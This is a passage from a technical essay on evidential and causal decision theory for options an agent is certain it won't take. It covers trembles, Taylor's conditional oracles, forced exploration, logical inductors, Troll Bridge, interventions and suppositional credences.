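If q is below 0.0193, B looks better than A, so the agent has a reason to decide on B more often. Above 0.0193, A looks better and the agent has a reason to decide on B less often. It has no reason to change only when q is exactly 0.0193. As e goes to zero, the q at which the agent has no reason to change also goes to zero, so in the limit the agent is again certain it will choose A. But B's trembling value is now 2, compared with 10 for an agent that didn't respond.

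B's trembling value can be anything from −10 to 2, depending on the slip rates, but this agent ends up certain of A whatever the rates are. It can't settle on a probability of choosing B that stays well above zero as the slips vanish, because nearly all of its B choices would then be deliberate, x would approach 1/2, and B would be worth about 0.

The tie at 2 is also misleading. For small e, about four-fifths of the agent's B choices are deliberate and worth 0 on average, and the other fifth are slips worth nearly 10. The average of 2 correctly measures how good it would be for the agent to learn that it had chosen B, but it is a poor guide to whether to decide on B. With e = 0.01, an agent that never decides on B gets 2.04 on average because of its lucky slips, and one that decides on B with probability 0.0193 gets exactly 2. A defender could treat "the agent *decides* on B" as the real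 option, which is worth 0 whenever q is positive. This would require trembles in the agent's decisions as well as in how it carries them out, because an agent that is certain of A also gives that proposition probability zero.

### Reflective oracles and the $5 equilibrium

Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* is the most thorough attempt to build trembles into evidential decision theory. Its agent is a program that knows its own source code, and it faces a difficulty that a human player does not. To evaluate its options, it has to consider possible worlds that each contain a copy of itself, and each copy is also considering the possible worlds. The calculation never ends unless there is some way to cut it short.

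An oracle cuts it short by supplying the answers. It has to be right about programs that consult it, including the agent, so its answers must form a fixed point, meaning that they come out true if the programs act on them. This limits what one can ask. A comment on *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* considers an agent that takes an action exactly when its probability of taking it is zero. No answer about that probability could be right. Taylor's oracles therefore only report which of two probabilities is greater, and they may give either answer when the two are equal.

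The construction starts with a finite list of programs that always halt and return 0 or 1. One of them describes the world and returns 1 if the agent wins. (To represent a utility of 1/2, it returns 1 half the time.) A conditional oracle is a complete table of answers to questions with the following form:

Is program m more likely to return 1, given that n returns 1, than program m′ is, given that n′ returns 1?

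The agent asks whether it is more likely to win given that it takes the $10 or given that it takes the $5, and takes whichever bill the answer favours. The list of programs is finite, so there are finitely many possible tables. Someone draws one at random from a probability distribution Q, and all the programs consult it. Q therefore determines how likely the agent is to take each bill.

Taylor then defines what it is for a distribution Q′ to be accurate about Q. Writing "m" for "m returns 1", and taking all probabilities from Q, the rule is that Q′ must give the answer "yes" with certainty if

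P(m and n) × P(n′) > P(m′ and n′) × P(n)

and "no" with certainty if the left side is smaller. This is just the comparison of P(m|n) with P(m′|n′), multiplied out to avoid dividing by zero. But if P(n) = 0, both sides are zero and the rule allows any answer.

A distribution can therefore be accurate about itself while the agent always takes the $5, which is the gap that ordinary reflective oracles leave.

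### Taylor's repair

Taylor closes the gap by allowing only answers that one can reach from fully mixed distributions, which give every possible table a positive probability. Under such a distribution, the agent has some chance of taking each bill, because some tables recommend one bill and some recommend the other.

Her stricter relation starts with all pairs (Q, Q′) in which Q is fully mixed and Q′ is accurate about Q, then adds every limit of such pairs. If this pairs one Q with several Q′s, the relation also pairs that Q with every mixture of them. A distribution is *reflective* if the resulting relation pairs it with itself. The new relation is the same as the old one for fully mixed distributions and at least as strict for all others, so it preserves every oracle answer that was already determined.

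Taylor proves that a reflective distribution always exists, so the stricter condition can always be met. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also used to prove that Nash equilibria and the equilibria of Selten's games with mistakes exist. The theorem concerns a rule that assigns each point of a closed, bounded, convex set a subset of that set. If every subset is convex and non-empty, and the rule's graph is closed (it contains its limit points), then some point lies in its own subset.

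Here the points are distributions over tables, and the subset for Q contains everything paired with Q. Adding the mixtures makes these subsets convex, and Taylor shows that it keeps the graph closed. To show that the subset for Q is never empty, she blends Q with a small share of a fully mixed distribution. Each blend has an accurate Q′. As that share shrinks to zero, some sequence of these Q′s converges, and its limit is paired with Q.

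To prove that the agent takes the $10, let the $10 count as winning and the $5 as losing. Under any fully mixed distribution, the agent takes each bill with positive probability, so both conditional probabilities are defined. The agent wins with probability 1 given that it takes the $10 and with probability 0 given that it takes the $5, so any accurate Q′ must favour the $10 with certainty. The same is true of every limit of such Q′s and of every mixture of those limits. A reflective distribution is one of these mixtures, so under it the agent always takes the $10.

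Taylor compares the result to trembling-hand equilibrium. Ordinary evidential decision theory allows any equilibrium between the agent's beliefs and its policy, while her version allows only those with near-equilibria arbitrarily close to them. The errors are in the oracle's answers, which the agent acts on faithfully. They are also hypothetical, because the agent at the fixed point never takes the $5, whereas an agent that explores sometimes takes the worse option.

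The same reasoning works for the card bet if a coin toss that doesn't depend on the oracle determines the colour of the card. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, A is worth 0.6, and B is worth 1 if the card is red and 0 if it is black. Under every fully mixed distribution, the card is independent of the agent's choice, so B is worth 0.5 and the agent takes A. This good result comes from the independence of the coin toss. If the colour instead depends on another program that consults the same table, then x depends on how the two programs' errors are correlated, which the definition of a reflective distribution doesn't determine.

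### Where three options cause trouble

Taylor's basic agent can choose between only two options. For three, she uses a chain of two agents. The first either takes one of the options or passes control to the second, which chooses between the other two. With bills of $5, $10 and $15, Taylor proves that the chain takes the $15. This rules out the possibility that the first agent never passes control because it expects the second to choose badly, while the second has no reason to choose well because it never gets control. She originally said that fully mixed oracles avoid this problem in general, but later added a correction that points to a comment with a counterexample.

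In the counterexample, the first agent chooses between a payoff of 0 and passing control to the second, which chooses between 1/2 and 1. Under one reflective distribution, the first agent always passes control and the second always takes 1/2. The second agent avoids 1 because it expects that if it chose 1, the first agent would have chosen 0. This "irrational threat" (the comment's term) affects the comparison even though the first agent has probability zero of choosing 0.

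Unequal error rates show how this can happen. Both agents consult the same table, so their errors can be correlated. Suppose that along the sequence of fully mixed distributions:

| First agent | Second agent | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| passes control | would take 1/2 | the rest |
| takes 0 | would take 1 | e |
| passes control | would take 1 | e² |
| takes 0 | would take 1/2 | e² |

Given that the second agent would take the 1, the chance that it gets control is e²/(e + e²), which is about e. Taking the 1 is therefore worth almost nothing to it, while taking 1/2 is worth almost 1/2. For the first agent, passing control is also worth almost 1/2, which is more than 0. So according to the accurate answers, the first agent should pass and the second should take 1/2, and the sequence converges to the same choices. The pattern is the same as in the card bet with slips at rates e and e², except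 that here the agents end up with half of what they could have had.

If the first agent erred equally often whatever the second was going to do, the threat would disappear and the second would do better to take the 1. But requiring all errors to be independent in this way would also remove correlations that an evidential agent has good reason to take into account, such as those between two copies of the same program. It would undermine the existence proof too, because a mixture of two distributions with independent errors usually doesn't have independent errors.

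The commenter suggests using questions with more than two possible answers, so that a single agent can choose among three options in one step. Another commenter proposes an oracle that names the best action. Either change should solve the problem for a single choice among three options, because the first agent no longer has a second agent to threaten. The first commenter concedes that the problem remains serious for a series of decisions and for several agents with a common goal.

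Taylor left open what happens when several of these agents play a game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. If errors near mutual cooperation mostly affect both players at once, defecting is a sign that the other player defects too. Defecting is then worth about 1, so both players cooperate. If errors near mutual defection are independent, cooperating is worth about 0, so both players defect. Both outcomes are reflective. Taylor's construction guarantees that each player's options have values, but different patterns of error can support opposite choices.

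## Forced exploration: agents that sometimes do act otherwise

The errors in Taylor's construction never happen, because the agent's error rate is zero in the limit. An engineer would instead make the agent take each option now and then. Every option then has positive probability, so the ratio formula gives it a value, which the agent can check against experience. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* lists this kind of exploration among the earlier solutions to the five-and-ten problem, and it is common in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error.

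Under the simplest rule, the agent picks an option at random with probability e and otherwise takes the option with the highest conditional estimate. If there are two options, each has a probability of at least e/2. An agent that always took the $5 would now occasionally take the $10 bill and find that it was worth $10.

### What exploration costs

Suppose e = 0.01 and exploring yields 1,000 less on average than taking the best option. The agent then loses an average of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 per decision for as long as it keeps exploring. In the card bet with x = 1/2, the expected loss is only 0.005 × 2 = 0.01 per decision, because half the explorations pick B, which is worth 2 less than A.

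The agent can lower the cost by exploring less as it gains experience, for example with probability 1/t on its t-th decision. The expected number of explorations in T decisions is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/T. This sum grows without limit, and if the explorations are independent of each other, the agent is certain to explore infinitely often. But the sum grows so slowly that the average cost goes to zero. With a loss of 1,000 per exploration:

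| Decisions | Expected explorations | Average cost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 52 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 0.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 0.014 |

The exploration rate can't fall much faster than 1/t. At 1/t², the expected number of explorations over an infinite future is only about 1.6, so the agent will almost certainly stop exploring at some point, perhaps before it has tried everything. But learning at a rate of 1/t is very slow. With two options, the agent tries each at random only about seven times in its first million decisions.

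Neither schedule helps much with a decision that comes up only once. Exploration can still make an option's value defined, but the agent can't learn from a trial that uses up its only choice.

Forced exploration is more dangerous when the harm is irreversible. If one of two options is fatal and e = 0.01, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving a thousand decisions (0.995^1,000). If it explores at a rate of 1/t, it is certain to take the fatal option eventually, for the same reason that it is certain to keep sampling every other option. In Pruss's choice between a donut and a year of torture, an agent with e = 0.01 would choose torture once in every 200 decisions on average. Its designer could exempt torture from exploration, but then the agent could again be certain that it won't choose torture, which would leave the value of torture undefined. The designer would also need another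 way to know that torture was bad enough to exempt.

### What the random device teaches

Suppose that in the card bet the agent always chooses A unless a random device, independent of the card, makes it choose B. It then chooses B equally often whether the card is red or black, so x = 1/2 and B is worth 0, just as with equal rates of error, but without taking a limit. If the agent plays many times with fresh cards, it can confirm the value of x, because about half of the cards will be red when the device picks B.

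But the agent has learned only what happens when the *device* picks B. Suppose the card is red 90% of the time when the agent chooses B for its own reasons, but only 50% of the time when the device chooses it. (This could happen if whoever arranged the cards can predict the agent's reasoning but not the device.) Choosing B deliberately would then be a sign of a red card and would be worth 8. An agent that chooses B only by exploring will estimate B's value at 0, and more exploration will only make it more confident of that estimate.

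The agent's history also matters. If a share s of its past B choices were deliberate, the proportion of red cards in its records for B is

0.9s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.5 + 0.4s

It therefore values B at 8s, which exceeds A's value of 2 when s is greater than 1/4. An agent will keep choosing whichever option it has mostly chosen on purpose. One that keeps choosing A does worse for as long as it plays than one that keeps choosing B, although both have accurate records.

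Keeping one record for the device's choices and another for the agent's own may not solve the original problem. An agent that always decides on A has no record of deciding on B, so it may still give that proposition credence zero. Soares and Fallenstein call it unsatisfactory to fix the undefined values by making the agent uncertain how it will act. They argue that an unusual act may be evidence of whatever caused it (cosmic rays, in their example) rather than of the act's merits. The card bet shows that the same thing can happen with an ordinary random device.

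### Agents that reason about their own programs

Exploration works only if the agent can't fully predict itself. A computer program usually gets its random numbers from a deterministic calculation, so an ideal reasoner that knew its own code could work out when it was going to explore. The rest of the time, it would again assign credence zero to the options it was going to reject.

A logical inductor is a reasoner of this more limited kind. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to every statement in a formal language and improves them over time. These include statements about what long-running programs will return and about the algorithm's own probabilities. The algorithm works like a betting market, in which many simple programs trade on the statements and the prices serve as credences. An agent that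 uses such a market can look up the expected reward conditional on its own program returning "take the $10".

Without exploration, this agent might still get stuck on the $5. Suppose that one very rich trader keeps betting that taking the $10 will bring nothing. The bet is conditional, so the market cancels it whenever the agent takes the $5, and the trader never loses any money. If the agent sometimes explores, it takes the $10 on some days, and the trader loses its bets. (According to *passing troll bridge*, the argument that the agent can get stuck has a gap, because a proof that the $10 brings $10 would let some other trader place an enormous bet on it. The post's author still suspects that the order in which proofs appear could lead the agent to settle on either bill.)

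An inductor agent can explore without randomizing by following the rule "if my credence that I will take this option is below e, take it". *Troll Bridge*, a post in which Abram Demski presents results by Sam Eisenstat, relates this to the chicken rule, an older rule for agents that reason by proof. If such an agent ever proves that it won't take an option, it immediately takes it.

The chicken rule is meant to stop the proof-based agent in the five-and-ten problem from reasoning its way to taking the $5. If the agent finds a proof that it takes the $5, and therefore doesn't take the $10, the rule makes it take the $10. Its logic would then have proved something false, so if the logic is sound, no such proof exists. This means "if I take the $10 I get $0" can no longer be provable merely because the agent provably doesn't take the $10. Unlike random exploration, the rule never lowers a sound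 agent's payoff, because the agent never has to carry it out.

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that has this protection without a separate rule. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some policy leads to each, and adopts the first policy for which it finds one. If it could prove that it won't adopt a policy, it could also prove that the policy leads to the best outcome, because an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. That would give it a reason to adopt the policy. The protection doesn't extend to other programs. When asked for the best output of a program that always returns "Low", the same procedure may answer "Medium" even though "High" would be better.

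### Troll Bridge

Demski's post shows how these rules can backfire. An agent gets 0 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge, but if it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. For an agent that explores, exploration counts as a bad reason.

A simple learner with e = 0.01 explores on 1% of rounds by flipping a coin and crossing on heads. If it never crosses by choice, all its crossings are explorations, and every one ends in an explosion. It estimates that crossing is worth −10, which is the correct average for its own crossings, so it keeps choosing not to cross and earns an average of −0.05 per round. If it crossed by choice, it would earn 10 on 99% of rounds and lose 10 on 0.5% of them, for an average of 9.85. Further exploration can't reveal this, because every exploratory crossing ends in an explosion.

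Whether a learner falls into this trap depends on its initial estimate of the value of crossing. Demski notes that if the estimate is high enough, the learner will cross by choice, get 10 nearly every time, and keep crossing. He doesn't think this version is very interesting, because there is nothing wrong with avoiding something that has hurt you every time you tried it. That is a fair defense of the learner, but exploration was supposed to make an agent's choices depend less on its initial beliefs, and here the agent's success still depends entirely on them.

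An agent that also reasons about its own program can refuse to cross whatever its initial beliefs. The argument concerns the sentence "if I cross, I get −10":

1. Suppose that the agent can prove this sentence, and that it crosses anyway.
2. It can also prove that staying is worth 0, so it didn't cross by choice.
3. It must have crossed because it was exploring, or because its logic is inconsistent, which the troll also punishes.
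4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

So if the sentence is provable, it is true, and the agent can prove this. Löb's theorem then implies that the sentence is provable, so the agent refuses to cross. The argument requires only that being blown up is worse than staying, even by a millionth of a point. Demski says that an exploring inductor agent might cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and never cross by choice again.

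A commenter thought this reasoning seemed sane, since an agent that crosses despite such a proof would have something wrong with it. Demski replies that a chess player has to work out what a move leads to before judging it insane. Otherwise the player might avoid a good move because it looks insane, even though it looks insane only because the player avoids it. The reply is convincing, and it describes the same circularity that made certainty about the $5 self-confirming. Demski doesn't conclude that agents should give up the chicken rule, because without it they would be vulnerable to the bad proofs in the five-and-ten problem, which he considers much more common.

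The inductor's failure may not be inevitable. According to *passing troll bridge*, an inductor will probably end up refusing to cross if its credence in a statement jumps to 1 as soon as someone proves the statement. The post therefore limits how large a bet each trader can make at once. A rich trader, called the enforcer, can then keep the market's estimate for crossing above its estimate for staying, even if someone proves that crossing is fatal. So the agent might cross by choice despite the proof, which means step 2 no longer follows and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The argument relies on an unproved but plausible conjecture about gambling games. It also requires the enforcer to start with enough money, so success again depends on the starting point. The author calls the construction "horribly hacky" and expects the right solution not to use exploration at all.

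### Testing promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, require an agent to justify its low estimates of options it doesn't take, without requiring it to choose at random. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The theory makes two demands:

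- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by taking the options it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

In the five-and-ten problem, let the $10 bill be worth 1 and the $5 bill 0.5. Suppose an agent always takes the $5 and estimates 0.5. If it never tests the hypothesis "take the $10, which pays 1", it violates the second demand. If it does test it, it gets exactly the predicted 1, so it can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. From some point on, its estimate must therefore be 1. Since it can't overestimate in the long run, it has to earn 1 on average, which means taking the $10 almost every time. The agent may reject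 the hypothesis "take the $5, which pays 1", because each test yields 0.5 less than predicted.

The theory does not specify what an option would have yielded if the agent had taken it. This matters in another of the paper's examples, where a safe option yields 1/2 and a risky one yields 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option and 0 if it chooses the risky one. An agent that knew its own choice and always picked the better option would contradict itself, because whichever option it was going to choose, the other would be better. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent avoids this contradiction. The risky option yields 0 every time the agent takes it, so the agent learns to take the safe one almost always.

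One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even one that has lost all its money can eventually bid again. In the paper's example, the i-th hypothesis receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. As with the probabilities in the 1/t schedule, each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, while the amount paid out per round goes to zero.

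In this design, the agent makes every choice in the same way, with no separate exploration step. If the card is red 90% of the time when the agent takes B on a hypothesis's recommendation, its tests will show this, which is an advantage over using a random device. Oesterheld and colleagues also argue that a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the decisions it covers, and an agent may not have a source of randomness independent of its rewards.

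But the theory's guarantees hold only in the long run, which can be very long. With the example allowance, the second hypothesis can bid more than 0.5 after four rounds, while the tenth has to wait about 3 × 10²¹ rounds if it has no other income. The theory also doesn't help with a single decision or a fatal option. If one of the hypotheses promises a reward of 1 for drinking the petrol in Hájek's restaurant, and the agent expects less than that from the wine, the agent has to try the petrol.

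### Positive credence without exploration

An agent's model can give every option a positive probability even if the agent never explores. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) require this of the models used by agents that take a series of actions in an environment that may contain information about them. They acknowledge that such a model is wrong about the agent, whose actual policy is deterministic. The agent doesn't have to explore by taking options it considers worse, but it also never gets evidence about the options it rejects.

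Meulemans and colleagues assume that, for agents that predict their own actions, every finite history has positive probability, and this assumption has the same limitation. They also assume that the agent's model gives some weight to the true universe, which includes the agent itself. The model's predictions then converge to the truth, but only along histories that the true universe can produce.

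The card bet shows how much this leaves out. Suppose an agent plays repeatedly and its model contains two possible universes. In the first, the true one, it always chooses A. In the second, it chooses B half the time, and the card is red only 10% of those times. Conditional on choosing B, the agent must be in the second universe, so x = 0.1 and B is worth −8. It therefore chooses A, and each time it does, the odds on the second universe halve. After ten rounds they are about a thousandth of what they were, but x is still 0.1. If the card would in fact be red 90% of the time when the agent chose B, the agent would never find out, even though both assumptions hold and it predicts its own behaviour better and better. Meulemans and colleagues allow for such mistakes. They prove that their agents approach a "subjective" equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs,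 and they define a separate equilibrium for agents whose beliefs about their similarities to others are correct.

Giving an option positive probability defines its expected utility, but the agent may still not learn the right value, even for options it takes. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an idealised agent that predicts its actions and observations together, using a mixture of all the probability distributions that a computer can approximate from below. In their test environment, which is about as simple as the five-and-ten problem, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives its choice as the reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the reward will match the action. An adversary has to choose these sequences, and no computer program could generate them, so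 the agent might never produce one. The failure also disappears if the mixture's probabilities, which can add up to less than 1, are rescaled to add up to 1, because the agent then learns any deterministic environment of the kind they consider, whatever actions it takes.

Conditioning on a whole policy instead of a single action brings back the original problem. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a parasite makes people fond of cats. An agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. If the agent conditions on its whole policy, which includes not petting any kitten it meets, it treats that policy as evidence that it is healthy and skips the doctor. An agent that conditions only on its next action goes to the doctor.

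An infinitely long policy, however, typically has probability zero even if every action in it has positive probability. If an agent gives each step of its policy a probability of 0.995, the probability that it follows the policy for a thousand steps is 0.995^1,000, or about 0.7%, and the probability that it follows the policy forever is zero. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by giving the agent a finite lifetime.

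Exploration makes this problem unavoidable for an agent that lives forever. With two options and an exploration rate of e_t at step t, the probability that the agent never departs from its preferred policy is

(1 − e_1/2) × (1 − e_2/2) × (1 − e_3/2) × ...

This product is positive only if the exploration rates have a finite sum, as they do at 1/t², and then the agent explores only finitely many times. If it explores forever, as it does at a constant rate or at 1/t, each individual action still has positive probability, but the probability that the agent always follows its preferred policy is zero.

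## Supposing the option in place of conditioning on it

Popper functions, infinitesimals, trembles and exploration all supply a conditional credence where the ratio formula gives 0/0. A more radical response is that an agent shouldn't condition on its options at all. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, compares the reports "I observed this barometer reading" and "I set the barometer to this reading". Conditioning on the reading treats them alike, but only the observed reading is evidence of a coming storm. An agent choosing an act is more like the person who sets the barometer, so conditioning may be the wrong method even when it gives an answer.

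Soares and Fallenstein object that an unusual act may be evidence of whatever caused it. They consider such correlations a more serious problem for evidential decision theory than the undefined value. If they are right, a better definition of conditional credence won't fix the theory.

### The causal formula

Causal decision theory uses the agent's credences about how outcomes depend on its acts. Let each K be a full hypothesis about this, which David Lewis called a dependency hypothesis. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the formula as

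U(A) = the sum, over the hypotheses K, of P(K) × u(A, K)

Here u(A, K) is the utility of doing A if K is true. The formula doesn't divide by P(A), so P(A) can be zero.

In the card bet there are two hypotheses, one for each colour of the card. The agent has credence 1/2 in each, so

U(A) = 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 2 = 2

U(B) = 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × (−10) = 0

The agent can therefore be certain that it will choose A and still work out that B is worse. The result is the same even if choosing B would be strong evidence of a red card. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* states the general rule that if the agent is certain that its acts have no influence on some state, supposing an act leaves its credence in that state unchanged.

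The calculation is this easy because the act and the colour of the card together determine the payoff. In Pruss's example, the coin can land either way even if the agent loads it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives Skyrms's formula for such cases, which weights each outcome by its probability conditional on both K and A. That probability is also undefined if P(A) = 0. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, writes the causal rule in a similar way and sets aside the case of P(A) = 0 in a footnote as "technical messiness". So Pruss has some reason to say that causal theorists end up with the same problem.

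Causal theorists can avoid conditioning on the act by having K state the chance that each outcome would have under each act. Gallow (2021), in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, notes that Lewis officially conditions on the act and K together, but that by Lewis's own Principal Principle the resulting probability should equal the chance. A causal theorist can use the chance directly, and loading the coin then has its usual value of $2.

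### Counterfactuals

The formula still needs an account of what *would* happen if the agent did something it won't do. Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981) weights each outcome O by the agent's credence in the proposition "if I were to do A, then O would happen". This proposition can be true even if the agent never does A, so the agent can give it positive credence when P(A) is zero.

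A related method, called imaging, moves credence between possible worlds. Each world in which the agent doesn't choose B passes its credence to the closest world in which it does:

| | A, red | A, black | B, red | B, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual credences | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Imaged on B | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Conditioning on B would discard the two worlds on the left and have nothing left to rescale.

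An option's value now depends on which worlds count as closest, and Pearl complains that imaging leaves this almost unconstrained. Suppose the agent would be tempted by B only if the card were red. Someone might then say that the closest world to "A, black" is "B, red", which would make B worth 10. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes the usual way to rule this out. The closest worlds match the actual world until about the time of the act, so the card keeps its colour. If the world is deterministic, they then depart from it through a small violation of the laws of nature. An agent that has deduced its choice from its own program can therefore still ask what would happen if it chose otherwise, as long as it is willing to imagine such a violation.

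Gibbard and Harper's rule also requires a fact about which outcome would result. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow imagines paying $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose it is indeterminate how the coin would land, so that "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false in every world. Both then have credence zero, so the bet's expected utility is zero and the rule permits the agent to take it.

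Pruss has the same worry about using counterfactuals for his coin. When a reader suggested them, he asked whether they required something like Molinism, a doctrine about what free creatures would do in circumstances that never arise. The reader replied that the credences in "if I loaded it, it would land heads" and "if I loaded it, it would not land heads" only have to add up to 1. Pruss answered that this still requires there almost surely to be a fact about how a coin that nobody tossed would have landed. Lewis's counterfactuals about chances don't require such a fact, since "if I loaded the coin, the chance of heads would be 1/4" can be true even if nothing settles how the coin would land. Joyce allows even the chances to be indeterminate. According to Gallow, Joyce then requires only that the agent's credence in an outcome, on the supposition of the act, lie between two bounds set by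 the agent's expectations about those chances.

### Interventions

Pearl's method starts with a causal model, which consists of a graph of what influences what and a mechanism for each variable. A mechanism is a function that gives the variable's value from the values of its direct causes and a random disturbance. To work out the effect of an act B, one replaces the mechanism that normally produces B with a fixed value and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Pearl writes this replacement as do(B).

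Suppose again that a faint mark on red cards influences the agent's choice. The model then has one mechanism for the card, a second by which the card influences the choice, and a third that determines the payoff from the card and the choice. Replacing the second mechanism with "choose B" means the card no longer influences the choice. The card is still red with probability 1/2, and B is worth 0.

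As a shortcut, Pearl also computes the new probabilities by dividing the old ones by the probability of the act given its causes. For an act that never happens, this gives 0/0 again. Using the mechanisms directly requires no division, because the payoff mechanism specifies a payoff for every combination of card and choice, including those that never occur. So the missing value comes from the causal model and can't be recovered from the agent's credences alone. Everitt and colleagues point out that do is defined only where someone has specified a causal graph.

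*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that intervening differs from conditioning. In its example, a hidden factor influences both X and Y. Learning that X = 1 raises the probability that Y = 1 from p to 1, but setting X to 1 leaves it at p. The marked card has the same structure if the agent chooses B only when the card is red.

### Suppositional credences as basic

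In April 2026, Pruss tentatively suggested that an agent might simply have suppositional credences. On this proposal, the agent has one set of credences for supposing that it leaves the coin fair and another for supposing that it loads the coin. The agent doesn't derive these from its other credences, conditional or unconditional. Its credence in heads on the supposition that it loads the coin is simply 1/4. Pruss thinks Pearl's do-operator is another version of this idea. He isn't sure about the proposal, because it gives agents a third kind of credence besides the two that decision theorists already recognise.

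The proposal also barely constrains these credences. Elga's general definition of supposing A requires only that the result obey the laws of probability and give A probability 1, which leaves the probability of B as open as the Popper axioms did. Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, add the constraint that a suppositional credence should match the agent's expectation of the corresponding conditional chance. For example, someone who supposes that they try to jump over a tall building and concludes that they would succeed is probably irrational, unless they have very unusual beliefs about gravity or their own jumping ability.

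### Joyce on two kinds of supposition

Joyce (1999), in *A General Theory of Conditional Beliefs*, argues that evidential and causal theorists don't disagree about value, since "all value is news value". Both evaluate an act by supposing that the agent performs it, but evidential theorists suppose it indicatively and causal theorists suppose it subjunctively. Arló Costa, in *Hypothetical revision and matter-of-fact supposition*, quotes Joyce's example of the difference. If Shakespeare did not write *Hamlet*, someone else did (indicative), but if Shakespeare had not written it, it presumably would not have been written (subjunctive).

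According to Joyce, indicative supposition never forces anyone to revise what they are certain of. Taken literally, this would prevent an agent that is certain of A from supposing B. Arló Costa objects that people make such suppositions all the time. For example, someone convinced that Oswald alone shot Kennedy can still accept that if Oswald didn't do it, someone else did. Arló Costa reports that Joyce allows an extension of conditional probability for these cases, and uses Popper functions to provide one.

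On Arló Costa's account, a person can give probability 1 to two kinds of belief. Full beliefs keep probability 1 whatever the person supposes, while expectations can lose it. In the example, the person fully believes that somebody shot Kennedy but only expects that it was Oswald. An agent in the card bet can therefore suppose B indicatively if "I will choose A" is only an expectation. If it is a full belief, B is an abnormal condition and the supposition is incoherent.

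Joyce's distinction suggests why causal theorists find it easier to assign a value to a zero-credence option, since people regularly use subjunctive supposition for things they are sure are false. But it doesn't show that only causal theorists can assign one.

### Does this favour causal theory?

The causal formula has an advantage in the five-and-ten problem. With a Popper function, an agent could be nearly sure that the $10 bill is genuine and yet expect it to be counterfeit conditional on taking it. The causal formula uses the agent's unconditional credence that the bill is genuine. If that credence is 0.99, taking the bill is worth $9.90, and the agent can update the credence in the normal way after hearing a bank clerk's report.

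But the formula needs causal inputs, which many evidential theorists hoped to do without. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions decision theorists who avoid causation because nobody has defined it in terms of observable phenomena. A mistaken causal model can also go uncorrected. If an agent's model wrongly includes a mechanism that destroys the $10 bill whenever the agent reaches for it, the agent will take the $5 and never find out that the model is wrong.

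The agent's credences in the hypotheses K can also depend on its credences about its own acts. Suppose the card is red with probability 0.9 given that the agent chooses B and 0.5 given that it chooses A. If p is the agent's credence that it will choose B, its credence that the card is red is 0.5 + 0.4p and U(B) = 8p, by the same arithmetic as for the exploring agent's records.

An agent certain it will choose A values B at 0, an agent certain it will choose B values B at 8, and neither has a reason to switch. The causal formula gives every option a value, but it supports whichever option the agent is already certain it will choose.

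In other cases, an agent's certainty about what it will do gives it a reason to do the opposite. Joyce discusses Andy Egan's example of someone deciding whether to shoot a king. A brain lesion makes people more likely to shoot, but also makes them miss. Shooting is worth −10 with the lesion and 10 without it, and refraining is worth 0. With Joyce's numbers, the probability of the lesion is 0.75 for someone who shoots and 0.125 for someone who doesn't. An agent certain that it will shoot therefore values shooting at −5, which is a reason to refrain, and one certain that it won't values shooting at 7.5, which is a reason to shoot. Joyce argues that an agent should act on its causal utilities only once further reflection would no longer change them. Here that happens when its credence in the lesion is 1/2 and both options are worth 0. This is a sensible way to handle the example, but the formula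 alone then doesn't determine when the agent should act on the values it gives.

### Is the repaired theory still evidential?

An evidential theorist can reply that a suitable Popper function gives the same answers without any new kind of supposition. The evidential value of an option is also an average over the hypotheses K:

V(A) = the sum, over the hypotheses K, of P(K|A) × V(A and K)

The evidential expected utility of A equals its causal expected utility, U(A), whenever P(K|A) = P(K) and V(A and K) = u(A, K). If the agent is certain of its choice and has finitely many options, some Popper function makes the two theories agree. For the option the agent is certain it will choose, P(K|A) = P(K). For the other options, the axioms don't fix the credences conditional on them, so the agent can give each rejected option its own rank and use the causal theorist's suppositional credences at that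 rank.

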